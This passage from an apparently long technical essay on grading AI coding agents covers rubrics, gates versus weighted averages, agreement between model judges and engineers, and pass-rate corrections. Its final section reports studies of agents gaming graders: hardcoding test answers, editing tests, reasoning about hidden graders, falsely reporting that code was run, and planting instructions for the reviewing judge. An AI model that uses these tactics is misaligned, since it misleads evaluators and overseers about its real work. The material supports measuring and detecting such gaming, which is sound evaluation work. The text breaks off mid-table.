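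| Fixed check, then model judge | 18.2% | 90.8% |
| Text pattern | 8.8% | 86.1% |
| Output of a command | 2.7% | 84.1% |
| Syntax tree | 1.0% | 89.3% |
| Consistency between files | 0.9% | 76.3% |

The pass rates don't show which method is strictest, because each method checks different rules.

The weak point of the combined method is the search. If it finds 90% of the violations and the model recognizes 95% of those, together they catch only 85.5%. The model can reject false matches, but it can't catch violations that the search missed. The search should therefore be too broad rather than too narrow, and include other ways of printing, such as `sys.stdout.write(`.

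Whenever a verdict involves a model, Huang and colleagues take the majority of three votes from GPT-5.2, so the verdict still depends on that model's tendencies. When they had Claude Opus 4.7 rejudge a sample of 200 verdicts, both models gave a usable answer on 116 and agreed on only 62.1% of those. Cohen's kappa was 0.163, where 0 means chance agreement. The sample was designed to cover all kinds of rules equally, so the figure may not hold for the whole benchmark. But GPT-5.2 had a part in almost 87% of the verdicts, and every verdict counts equally, so the final ranking depends very largely on GPT-5.2's judgments. Huang and colleagues advise against reading much into the order of models ranked next to each other.

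### When an average hides a broken build

Suppose the grade for the CSV export task is a weighted average with a pass mark of 0.7, and the release build has a weight of 0.2. An agent writes an excellent export feature but breaks `make release`. Because `shelf` is written in Python, the other tests can run it from source, and they all pass. The patch scores 0.8 and passes, although nobody can release the program.

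With a pass mark of 0.7, failing a single criterion is enough to fail an attempt only if that criterion's weight is above 0.3. The weights sum to 1, so at most three criteria can weigh that much, and the `shelf` rubric has five blockers. Raising the pass mark doesn't help much either. At 0.9 the broken build would fail, but if the other seven criteria share the remaining 0.8 equally, a patch whose only fault is unclear help text would fail too.

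The cap from ExpertCrowd-SWE solves this problem. If the build is a blocker with a cap of 0.60, the patch drops from 0.8 to 0.60 and fails. It still scores higher than a patch that does almost nothing, which a gate wouldn't allow. But patches that would have scored above the cap all get the same score, so a 0.95 and a 0.65 both become 0.60.

### When gates reject good work

Gates have the opposite weakness. Suppose the author of the `shelf` rubric makes useful error messages a blocker too, so that there are six gating criteria. (The average task in sudo L7 also has about six.) Suppose also that a model judges all six, and that it is right 95% of the time when the work meets a criterion. A good patch passes only if the judge gets every one of the six right:

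0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735

The scheme therefore fails about 26% of good patches. An agent that did every task perfectly would score 74%.

Fixed code can decide four of the six: dependencies, folders, the build and quoting. If each of these rules is right 99.5% of the time on good work, the probability of passing becomes:

0.995⁴ × 0.95² ≈ 0.885

That cuts the false fails to about 12%. The two judged criteria cause most of the rest, so time is better spent on their wording than on making the four rules even more reliable.

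Both accuracy figures are assumptions, and 95% is probably too high. Engineers agreed with candidate judges for sudo L7 on only 85–86% of verdicts, about as often as they agreed with each other. If the judge is right 90% of the time and decides all six criteria, it fails 47% of good patches. The 99.5% figure is also too high for a rule that forbids a common, valid approach.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so a mistake on one criterion doesn't make a mistake on another more likely. But a judge that misunderstands the whole patch may get several criteria wrong at once. If the judge's errors always came together, they would all fall on the same 5% of good patches and only those would fail, compared with 30% if the errors never coincided. Clustered errors therefore make gates less harmful than the calculation suggests.

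Errors that repeat from one attempt to the next are worse than random ones because voting doesn't remove them. Taking the majority of three votes on each criterion cuts false fails from 26% to about 4% if the judge's mistakes are random. But if the judge misreads one gating criterion the same way every time, every good attempt at that task fails.

How do gates compare with an average on bad patches? Suppose a patch has one fatal fault that the judge overlooks 20% of the time, and the judge is right 95% of the time on the other five criteria. With six equal weights and a pass mark of 0.7, a patch needs five passes out of six. With independent errors, the two rules give these results:

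| Rule | Good patch fails | Patch with one fatal fault passes |
|---|---|---|
| All six criteria must pass | 26% | 15% |
| The average must reach 0.7 | 3% | 81% |

When one verdict is wrong, averaging lowers the grade of good work much less than gates do, but it also takes little off for a fatal fault. Gates are therefore better for deciding which patches to release. The average is more useful for tracking whether a new version of an agent is getting closer on hard tasks, provided the team doesn't count 0.7 as a pass.

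### One fault, several criteria

A single fault can fail several criteria. In sudo L7, 241 of the 1,287 criteria count toward more than one aspect of the agent's behavior. If the agent reports running a check that it didn't run, this can count against both verification and truthful reporting. Double counting can't change whether the attempt passes, because missing one gating criterion is already enough to fail it. It does affect a breakdown by behavior, and an average would count the fault twice.

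The effect can be large when one check depends on another. Suppose the grader for `shelf` runs the released program instead of the source code. If the release doesn't build, the tests for quoting, help text and error messages can't run, so they fail too. With weights of 2 for blockers and 1 for the rest, the patch loses 6 of its 13 points for one mistake and scores 0.54.

Huang and colleagues handle this by keeping only the most severe of the linked failures and marking the others as untestable, which excludes them from the calculation. For `shelf`, that would leave the failed build and four criteria that don't depend on it, so the patch would earn 7 of 9 points, or 0.78. This score reflects the agent's known faults more fairly, but it also puts a program that nobody can release above a pass mark of 0.7. If dependent failures are removed from an average, the check they depend on should therefore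 be a gate.

The same problem arises when a judge sees the test results and the tests also count separately toward the grade. A failed test lowers the automated score, and the judge may mark the code down again for the same reason. To avoid this, the judge needs criteria that the tests don't cover.

### Criteria that don't apply

Sometimes a rule doesn't apply. If an agent is told to validate the configuration after changing it but never changes it, the agent has neither followed nor broken the rule. Harness-IF removed 2,320 of its 40,104 verdicts because the agent had no opportunity to follow the rule.

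Removal is usually the right choice, but then different agents are graded on different rules. An agent that attempts less may be graded on fewer of the hard ones. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated their main comparison on the 72.7% of cases in which all 12 models had received a clear pass or fail. Their main finding, that every model does worse on rules that go against its habits, still held.

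They also drop a rule if at least half of the agents fail to produce what is needed to test it, such as the file the rule covers. This protects agents from badly designed tasks, but it could also excuse a failure that most agents share. A rule that counts for one group of models might also be dropped for another.

Giving full marks for something that wasn't tested is more questionable. ClawEnvKit sets robustness to 1 when no errors occur during a run. About a quarter of its tasks use files and no simulated services, so it has nowhere to inject errors and the agent gets the robustness points automatically. EvalBuilder describes a scheme that uses a score for the answer's structure when there is no score from running tests. The totals then look comparable although they measure different things.

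In sudo L7, 90 criteria give extra credit for work beyond the request, such as raising an important open question. These criteria count toward the grade only when the agent meets them, so an agent that does only what was asked loses no points.

### Partial marks

An export feature that handles commas and quotation marks but fails on line breaks meets only part of the quoting criterion. sudo L7 counts a partial verdict as a miss, ExpertCrowd-SWE allows any mark from 0 to 1 on a criterion, and Harness-IF leaves its 168 partial verdicts out of its main accuracy figures. If eight of ten equally weighted criteria pass, one is partial and one fails, the score is 0.80 when the partial counts as a miss, 0.85 when it earns half a mark and 0.89 when the grader leaves it out.

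Splitting a criterion can often avoid partial verdicts. Commas, quotation marks and line breaks can each have their own test, for example, and the author can decide which are essential. If a partial verdict is still possible, a gate needs a definite rule for it. For something like data loss, it is safer to count a partial verdict as a miss.

### When the judge doesn't answer

When a call to the judge model fails or takes too long, ClawEnvKit gives the judged part a neutral mark of 0.5. This raises the grade of bad work and lowers the grade of good work.

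In one of ClawEnvKit's examples, the agent has to recover a damaged database. Half of the completion score comes from a judge, 45% from words such as "journal" and "checkpoint" in the agent's report, and only 5% from whether the recovered file exists. Suppose an agent writes a report with all the right words but recovers nothing, and the call to the judge times out. The timed-out call scores 0.5, so completion is 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. Robustness is 1 because the task uses no services. The final score is therefore 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 = 0.76, which is above the default threshold of 0.5 for solving a task.

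A benchmark should retry a failed call and, if the retry also fails, record the verdict as missing. sudo L7 reruns any attempt that ends in an infrastructure error and excludes the attempt if no rerun gives a valid grade. As a result, one of the 19 models has a pass rate based on fewer attempts than the others. Excluding attempts can also bias a score, for example if the longest transcripts are the ones that time out, so a benchmark should publish the number of missing grades.

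### Store the verdicts and report them beside the total

The stored verdicts let anyone see how much a result depends on the scoring rule. Suppose two agents attempt the CSV export task. Agent A's only fault is that the release no longer builds. Agent B meets every blocker but writes no documentation, unclear help text and poor error messages. The same sixteen verdicts give these grades, with the original five blockers:

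| Scoring rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Weighted average (blockers count double) | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Weighted average, capped at 0.60 if a blocker fails | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Weighted average, zero if a blocker fails | 0 | 0.77 |
| Every blocker must pass, the rest don't count | Fail | Pass |

With a plain average and a pass mark of 0.7, A passes and B fails. Every rule that treats the build as essential fails A and passes B. Readers could not discover this difference from a published total without the verdicts.

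For each criterion, the record should include the verdict, the evidence, and the grader and its version. "Partial", "not applicable" and grader errors each need their own value, because nobody can recover them later from a number such as 0.5. A report can then show the pass rate on mechanical checks, the judged score and the number of missing verdicts next to the total. Zhang and colleagues keep the score for each category of their PETSc evaluation so that users can tell whether a low total comes from a failed check, an inaccurate answer or a model's opinion of the code.

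Separate scores also help locate a judge's bias. Podivilov and colleagues compared transcripts from GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice, once with each model as the judge. The judges picked different winners in 23% of the comparisons, and when they disagreed, each usually favored its own family. The pleasantness score alone accounted for half of the net bias, so a reader who distrusts it can average the other scores instead.

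The judge's written reasons are also worth keeping. Kimi K2.6 came last of the 17 entries in AgentLens, with a quality index of 28.1. The judge's reviews of its tool use mention badly formed tool requests in 20 of 21 cases, and the team traced the problem to the service it had used to access the model. When the requests were well formed, Kimi used the tools successfully.

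## How well do mixed grades match human review?

A good grade should predict whether a project's maintainers would merge a patch into its code, whichever checks and judges the grade combines. The most direct evidence is about grades based on tests alone, and it shows how much static checks and model judges would have to add.

### What tests alone miss

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 compared test results with a fuller review of the same patches. It used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, `stdlib-js` and `hypothesis`. Each task had taken the projects' developers between 20 minutes and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running in a basic agent, passed the developers' tests 38% of the time.

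METR then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand, and none was ready to merge. Eleven had failed the tests and four had passed. The four had these faults:

| Fault | Patches, out of 4 | What could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Major parts of the work have no adequate tests | 4 | Model judge or person, helped by running the agent's tests |
| Documentation is missing or below the project's standards | 3 | Static check if it is missing, otherwise a model judge or person |
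| Linting, formatting or typing faults | 3 | Static check |
| Other quality faults, such as verbose or brittle code | 2 | Model judge or person |
| The main function is wrong or incomplete | 1 | Better execution tests |

A linter, a formatter and a type checker could have flagged three of the four patches, and they take almost no compute to run. But an agent can pass all of these checks by running the formatter and fixing the warnings, without adding the missing tests or improving the poor documentation. A person or a model has to read the patch to find those problems.

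The test results were still related to the quality of the work. METR estimated that the four patches that passed the tests needed an average of 26 minutes of human work to be ready to merge. The average for all 15 was 42 minutes, which implies about 48 for the eleven that failed. METR calls these estimates rough, and four patches are far too few to show how common each fault is. The reviewers were also METR's own staff, who may be stricter or more lenient than the projects' maintainers.

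### Would maintainers merge patches that pass the tests?

For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, published in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and decided whether they would merge each one. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

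Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. To check this, it also showed maintainers 31 failed patches for 27 tasks, and they found valid work on only one task.

On average, the maintainers' merge rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test pass rate. But maintainers also refuse some good work, so METR gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68%. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, which reduces the average gap to 24.2 points. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would merge about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

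Maintainers refused code that was already in their projects mostly because of details. On average, they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them as at least 80% of the way there. Details don't seem to be the main reason they refused AI patches, because METR found much the same gap when it counted every patch rated above 80% as a pass. Some patches that passed the tests broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem.

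The adjusted gap is less certain than METR's error bars suggest, because the error bars are calculated as if the 68% were exact. That figure comes from only 47 patches, so its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%. Dividing by 54% or 80% instead gives a gap of about 15 or 29 points, so the tests overestimate merge rates in either case. The gap also differed between projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so nobody can tell whether the project or the maintainer is unusually strict.

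METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents because every test-passing patch in the earlier study would have needed tests added. But the agents were at a disadvantage in having one attempt and no feedback, since human contributors usually revise their patches after a review. The maintainers also couldn't use their projects' normal automated checks, so some of their objections may concern faults that a linter would have reported before review.

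The study's agents used models that are now old, released between mid-2024 and September 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR found weak evidence that test scores were rising faster than merge rates, by 9.6 points a year, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when it included only models that were the best available at their release. The gap between test scores and merge rates could therefore be larger or smaller for current agents.

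Neither study compared a mixed grade with the maintainers' decisions. The studies show that a grade based only on tests leaves out many things maintainers care about, some of which are easy to check. Whether a rubric and a model judge can assess the rest depends on how well the judge's verdicts match human reviewers' verdicts.

### Engineers and judges on sudo L7

Heiner and colleagues had software engineers judge individual criteria on agents' attempts, which is the same job the model judge does. They also compared pairs of attempts at the same task and picked the better one. The study covered 14 tasks, and for five of them a second engineer labeled everything again independently. The table shows how often the second engineer and three candidate judges agreed with the first engineer on those five tasks:

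| | Second engineer | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict on a criterion (293 verdicts) | 85% | 85% | 86% | 86% |
| Same preferred attempt (15 pairs) | 14 | 14 | 13 | 9 |

By the first measure, a judge is as good as a second engineer. But when all three models gave the same verdict on a criterion, both engineers saw that verdict before confirming or overturning it, which could raise their agreement with the models and with each other. Suppose the models were unanimous on 60% of the verdicts and the engineers confirmed every one. The engineers disagreed on 15% of all verdicts, and those disagreements would all fall in the remaining 40%, where the engineers would agree only 62.5% of the time. Heiner and colleagues don't report how often the models were unanimous, so the size of the effect is unknown.

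The 293 verdicts also carry less information than 293 independent ones would, because many concern the same task or the same attempt. The reported 95% interval for the second engineer is 78% to 92%, about as wide as 100 independent verdicts would give.

GPT-6 Astra matched the engineer's verdicts on single criteria as often as the other models did, but it agreed with the engineer on which attempt was better in only 9 of 15 pairs. That could be chance, since the 95% interval runs from 32% to 84%. The result is still a reason to be careful about treating agreement on single criteria as evidence that a judge can rank whole attempts.

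The table doesn't include GPT-6 Sol, the judge that produces the benchmark's published scores. Heiner and colleagues chose it after an internal comparison that included the human labels and found it on par with frontier models at a much lower price. That is a sensible way to choose a judge, but the published agreement figures are for three other judges.

### A judge with a test procedure for every criterion

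Judges can match people more closely when each criterion comes with exact instructions. *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-driven Annotation and Evaluation* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PRDBench, in which agents build 50 Python projects from written product requirements. Each of its 1,258 criteria includes a command to run and an expected result. A judge called PRDJudge runs the command and gives a score of 2 if the result is right, 1 if the program runs but the result is wrong, and 0 if the program doesn't run.

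To test PRDJudge, two people scored each item separately. A third settled their disagreements and rechecked a tenth of the items they had agreed on. PRDJudge matched the human score on 91.8% of 513 items from agents whose work was also used to train it, and on 92.7% of 605 items from agents that were not. People agreed with each other 95.8% of the time, but they needed more than ten minutes per item, while PRDJudge took less than two.

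PRDJudge is a fairly small open model that Fu and colleagues trained on 911 examples of correct judging. Before this training, the model matched human judgments on only 70.5% of the first set and 55.5% of the second. Larger general-purpose models matched them on 87% to 91% without special training, so a team without thousands of human labels could still match human review fairly well.

These results are close to a best case because PRDJudge mostly interprets test output and doesn't have to judge whether a design suits the codebase. The agreement also depends on projects having the interfaces that the tests expect. When Fu and colleagues let agents choose their own interfaces, PRDJudge had to adapt the tests to each project, which made it hard to distinguish the agents' errors from the judge's. The researchers consider fixed interfaces more reliable for now.

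### Cognition's 81% figure

Cognition makes the boldest claim about the accuracy of a mixed grade, but states it in two ways. In the June 2026 announcement of FrontierCode, Lu and colleagues first report an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, and later 81% fewer misclassification errors than "other leading benchmarks". The second claim covers more benchmarks and more kinds of error, since they define misclassification to include both false passes and false fails.

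Reducing false passes by 81% could reduce total errors by much less. Suppose an older benchmark gives 10 false passes and 20 false fails per 100 verdicts. If only the false passes fall by that much, about 2 false passes and all 20 false fails remain, so total errors fall by 27%.

A relative reduction is also hard to interpret without the starting rate. An 81% reduction would leave 5.7% of verdicts wrong if the older benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, got 30% wrong, and 1.9% if it got 10% wrong. SWE-Bench Pro is also easy to improve on, since OpenAI estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Lu and colleagues say the 81% figure comes from an analysis of agents' attempts, but they don't say who decided which verdicts were wrong.

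FrontierCode's quality control gives better grounds for confidence. Each task's author tries to pass the grader with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a valid but unusual one to see whether the grader rejects it. The author also writes four solutions meant to score across the range from 0 to 100%. Cognition's researchers solve a random subset of the tasks themselves to check that the grading is fair. These trials test the whole grade, but an author who forgot a requirement when writing the rubric may also forget it when writing the bad solutions.

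The 81% figure predates FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition released in October 2026. The new version has different tasks and many more blocking criteria, so it needs its own error rate. Cognition also audited the tasks more thoroughly and often found subtle problems in the patches that the projects had merged. The reference solution now differs from the merged patch in 80% of tasks, up from 60% in version 1.0. One automated audit found a security vulnerability in a project's own code. Like METR's 68%, these findings suggest that a maintainer's past decision to merge a patch is an imperfect standard for good work.

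### How to compare a grader with people

Reviewers should label each attempt before they see its grade and without knowing which agent did the work. At least two should label each attempt separately, and a third can settle disagreements. The original labels are worth keeping because they show how often reviewers agree with each other, which is the human baseline. If two engineers agree on 85% of verdicts, a judge that agrees with one of them on 85% is doing about as well as can be expected, although the criteria may need clearer wording.

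Work already known to be good provides another baseline, as in METR's study. Reviewers who see several patches for the same task may become stricter or more lenient as they go. METR checked whether review order affected the decisions and found no sign that it did.

A random sample is often a poor use of the labelers' time. Suppose a judge has given 900 passes and 100 fails. A random sample of 200 verdicts would include only about 20 fails. It is better for people to label a stratified sample, for example 100 passes and 100 fails. Say they find that 20 of the passes should have been fails and 10 of the fails should have been passes.

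The next step is to scale these counts back up. The 100 sampled passes stand for 900, so the judge probably made 180 false passes. It also made 10 false fails, and its other 90 fails were right. The judge therefore accepted 180 of the 270 pieces of bad work, or 67%. Without scaling, the figure would be 20 out of 110, or 18%, which would make the judge look much stricter than it is. The same method works for sampling by agent, programming language or type of criterion.

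### Agreement, kappa and the two error rates

Two raters who pass most of the work will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person and a judge give 200 verdicts each, and both pass 80% of the work:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person passes | 145 | 15 | 160 |
| Person fails | 15 | 25 | 40 |
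| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The two graders agree on 170 of 200 verdicts, or 85%. If each had passed 80% of the work at random, both would have passed 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of it and both would have failed 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Chance agreement is therefore 68%, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53.

The meaning of 85% agreement depends on how much of the work passes. If both raters passed half of the work, kappa would be 0.70, but if both passed 90%, it would be only 0.17. The agreement figures for sudo L7 and PRDBench come without pass rates, so they are hard to interpret. Kappa also depends on the pass rate, so the same judge can get a lower kappa on an easier set of tasks without judging any worse.

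Neither figure separates the judge's two kinds of error, rejecting good work and accepting bad work. If the person's labels are right, the judge in the table rejects 15 of the 160 good pieces of work (9%) but accepts 15 of the 40 bad ones (38%). A validation study should report both error rates.

### The parts and the total

A grade can be wrong even when each of its verdicts is right. The `shelf` rubric doesn't cover what should happen if the CSV file already exists. An export command that silently overwrites the file could meet all eight criteria, but a careful maintainer would still reject the patch. Having people relabel the eight criteria wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would agree with every verdict.

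Small errors on single criteria can also add up. Suppose one attempt truly meets 16 of 20 criteria and another meets 14, and a judge gets each verdict right 86% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will score the better attempt higher only about two thirds of the time, with a tie in about 15% of cases and the wrong order in about 19%. This may partly explain why a judge can match engineers on single criteria and still disagree with them about which attempt is better.

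Human reviewers should therefore judge both the whole patch and each criterion. They can decide whether they would merge the patch before they see the rubric. If they reject a patch that received a passing grade, their judgments of the criteria help explain the disagreement. Either the grader gave a wrong verdict, the scoring rule gave a serious fault too little weight, or the rubric lacks a criterion that would have caught the problem.

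An easier way to test the total score is to grade patches whose quality is already known. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, every reference solution must score 1 and a change with no effect must score 0. Nearly half of the tasks also come with other control patches, including alternative solutions and lazy or adversarial attempts, which the grader has to classify correctly. Anyone can rerun these controls after changing a check or a judge. But the people who wrote the controls decided in advance which ones were good, so the controls can't show whether the rubric matches an independent maintainer's decisions.

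### Correcting a pass rate

A judge's sensitivity is the share of good work it accepts, and its specificity is the share of bad work it rejects. Once people have measured both, they can estimate how many attempts really succeeded.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, and passes 60% of an agent's patches. Some of those passes are bad patches that it wrongly accepted. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains, the observed pass rate combines the two groups:

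observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to model judges:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the share of good patches is (0.60 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.75, or about 53%. As a check, if 533 of 1,000 patches are good, the judge accepts about 507 of them and about 93 of the 467 bad ones, for a total of 600, or 60%.

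METR's adjustment is a special case of this formula in which the maintainers are the judges. Their sensitivity is 68%, and METR in effect assumes that their specificity is 100%, meaning that they never accept a bad patch. If they accepted 5% of bad patches, the models' average adjusted merge rate would be about 28% instead of 33%. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers accept good AI patches as often as good human ones.

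The corrected rate has a wider margin of error than the observed one because the error rates used in the correction are also estimates. If the observed 60% comes from 500 independent attempts, its margin is about 4 points either way. If sensitivity was measured on 100 good patches and specificity on 100 bad ones, the margin for the corrected 53% is about 8 points. Publishing the corrected rate with the observed rate's margin would overstate the benchmark's precision.

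### Why one correction doesn't fit every agent

The correction can be reused for another agent if the judge makes the same errors on both agents' work, even if one agent succeeds more often than the other. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this by changing the share of good answers, and the correction stayed almost unbiased.

The correction fails when the second agent's bad work is harder to recognize. In the earlier example of two equally good agents, it turned a false gain of 3 points into one of 10, because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which was only 0.3 there. For the judge with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the divisor is 0.75, so the correction enlarges every difference between two agents by a third, including differences that come only from the judge.

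Li measured the effect by estimating each judge's error rates on one agent's work and using them to correct the judge's scores for another agent. This correction raised the average error in comparisons between the agents from 4.3 points to 6.7. It still helped in about 40% of the comparisons, but identifying which ones requires labeling work by both agents.

Differences between tasks cause the same problem. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) used error rates from a full test set to correct scores on subsets, most of them easier than the full set. Of 35 corrected values, 30 came out above 100%. Readers can see from an impossible value that the error rates don't fit the subset, but a wrong correction from 60% to 53% would look plausible.

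Evaluators can't safely assume which agent a judge will favor. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overrated models weaker than themselves, partly because judge and model chose the same wrong answers. For code, however, Li found that judges were more lenient toward failed patches from stronger agents. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends measuring errors separately for each pair of judge and model.

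That takes a lot of labeling. Each agent would need 500 graded attempts and its own 200 labeled patches to get the 8-point margin calculated above. Even then, two agents' corrected rates would have to differ by more than 11 points to clearly exceed the noise. For smaller differences, people can spend the same time reviewing both agents' patches for the same tasks and deciding which they would merge.

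## How do agents game rules and judges?

Most of the wrong verdicts described so far come from a faulty check or a mistaken judge. An agent can also cause a wrong verdict by working out what a grader looks for and supplying only that.

### Honest errors, narrow fitting and reward hacking

Suppose an agent is adding CSV export to `shelf`, and the tests it can run include titles with commas and quotation marks but none with line breaks. If it writes a general export function that mishandles line breaks because of a bug, it has made an honest error. If it adds code for commas, then for quotation marks, and stops as soon as the tests pass, it has fitted its work narrowly to those tests. If its code recognizes the titles in the tests and prints the expected output for each, it is reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. All three patches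 pass those tests but corrupt a title with a line break.

All three would fail a held-out test with a line break, so that test wouldn't distinguish them. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, while a held-out test joins them and groups the result. Every model scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the held-out ones.

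Zhao and colleagues count this whole gap as reward hacking. That label fits their most extreme case, a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized answers to the test inputs. But an agent that tries honestly and fails to make the features work together also produces a gap. This may be why weaker models had larger gaps, while two other studies cited in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) generally found more hacking among stronger models.

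Researchers also disagree about which actions count as hacks. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts every edit to the test files but allows agents to read them. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, count reading them as a hack. The same behavior could therefore give a hacking rate of zero in one study and a high rate in the other.

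### What fixed rules invite

An agent can satisfy a fixed rule without meeting the rule's purpose. If a rule requires a documentation file, the agent can create a placeholder. If a linter must report no warnings, the agent can suppress a warning without fixing the fault. It can also write special cases for the inputs in a visible test, or edit the test until the existing code passes.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes changing the tests or their expected outputs from tampering with the software that runs the tests. It also lists "evaluator-aware patching", in which the agent reasons about hidden tests or the grader when choosing its final patch.

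Many of these actions have honest uses. Engineers silence false alarms from linters. A requested change in behavior can make an old test wrong, and a good agent will then update the test. An edit is easier to judge when the instructions forbid it. *The Verification Horizon* describes an agent working on Django that added a file to the test folder while acknowledging that it wasn't supposed to modify the tests.

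### What model judges invite

A judge that reads the agent's account of its work may give credit for things that never happened. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an early version of the model that rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game. The model reported that one version of the opponent won decisively "in my runs", although it could not run code. On a set of training tasks shared by several models, an automated classifier found that Mythos 5.1's final report contradicted its actions in 0.18% of attempts. The classifier flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rate is probably higher.

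An agent can also make unsupported claims in code comments, such as that a function handles every edge case. Such reassurance may not raise its scores much, since Faros AI found that adding comments barely changed a judge's scores, and Li found the same for agents' closing messages. Text addressed to the grader, such as a comment containing instructions for the model that reviews the patch, is more worrying. This is a form of prompt injection, in which text that a model is supposed to examine influences it as an instruction would. None of the studies described here measures how often coding agents do this unprompted.

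In most of its long coding attempts early in reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 reasoned about how its work would be graded, even when the prompt didn't mention a grader. Anthropic doesn't think most of this reasoning led to gaming.

### EvilGenie

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026; first published November 2025) provides the best evidence on how well tests and judges detect gaming. It uses 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. Gabor and colleagues call nine of them ambiguous because the tests reject some valid answers or contradict the problem statement.

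Each agent had ten minutes in a folder with the problem, a solution template, a file of test cases and a script that ran them. It could read and edit all four files, so cheating was easy. The researchers had removed 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, and used them as held-out tests without telling the agents.

They tested three commercial agents: Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also ran ten models in one simple agent scaffold, with a model judge but no held-out tests. For the commercial agents, a person reviewed any attempt that failed only held-out tests, changed a test file or was flagged as suspicious by any of five model judges.

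Gabor and colleagues counted an attempt as a hack if it hardcoded answers to test cases or changed the testing procedure to make it easier to pass. They counted "heuristic" solutions separately. These have some real structure but don't solve the problem in general, for example by searching small inputs properly and always returning 0 for large ones. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

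| | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks on 145 unambiguous problems | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Heuristic solutions on those problems | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Hacks on 9 ambiguous problems | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Agents rarely hacked when the tests were fair, but often did when they were unfair. On some of the ambiguous problems, an agent had almost no honest way to pass. Faulty tests therefore encourage hacking, in addition to failing correct work.

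The held-out tests alone were a poor way to detect hacks. Across the three agents, 14 solutions passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Seven of these were hacks, three were heuristic solutions, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Seven other hacks didn't fit this pattern. Three failed even the visible tests, because an agent that hardcodes a few answers can still get the rest wrong. The other four passed every visible and held-out test. Three of those were on ambiguous problems, and in the fourth, Gemini had edited the test script but submitted a correct solution. Three of Claude's heuristic solutions also passed every test.

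The judges did better. GPT-5, one of them, read the problem and the final solution but not the tests or the transcript. On 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, it missed 2 of 12 hacks and raised 3 false alarms. Both misses were on a problem whose tests had a wrong expected answer. The judge couldn't see the tests, so code written to match the wrong answer could look like an ordinary mistake.

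These figures are uncertain. With only 12 hacks, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 2% to 48%. People also checked only a few of the unflagged solutions, so a hack that escaped every detector would probably not appear in the count. Contest problems are short, and the results may not hold for more complex tasks. Gabor and colleagues note that METR found more false alarms on its more complex tasks, 4.6% compared with 1%, and that another study found judges much less reliable on SWE-bench than on LiveCodeBench.

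Gabor and colleagues suggest using held-out tests as a first filter because they are cheaper than a judge and less vulnerable to prompt injection. On the unambiguous problems, only 9 of the 435 submissions passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one. A judge could read just those nine to separate the hacks from the honest errors, at about 2% of the cost of reading all 435.

This filter is enough to protect a score that depends on passing all the tests, because a hack that fails the visible tests scores nothing. It would still let through heuristic solutions that pass all the tests, and it would undercount attempts to hack. *Countdown-Code* (2026) counts hacks only among solutions that pass the visible tests, since a model that fails every test would otherwise appear to have a hacking rate of zero. The right choice depends on whether the goal is to measure how often hacks succeed or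 how often agents try them.

### How often do current agents game graders?

Measurements from 2026 range from almost never to almost always:

| Source | Model | What counts as gaming | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Earning reward with answers or hidden tests from outside the task | About 0.06% of coding attempts in training |
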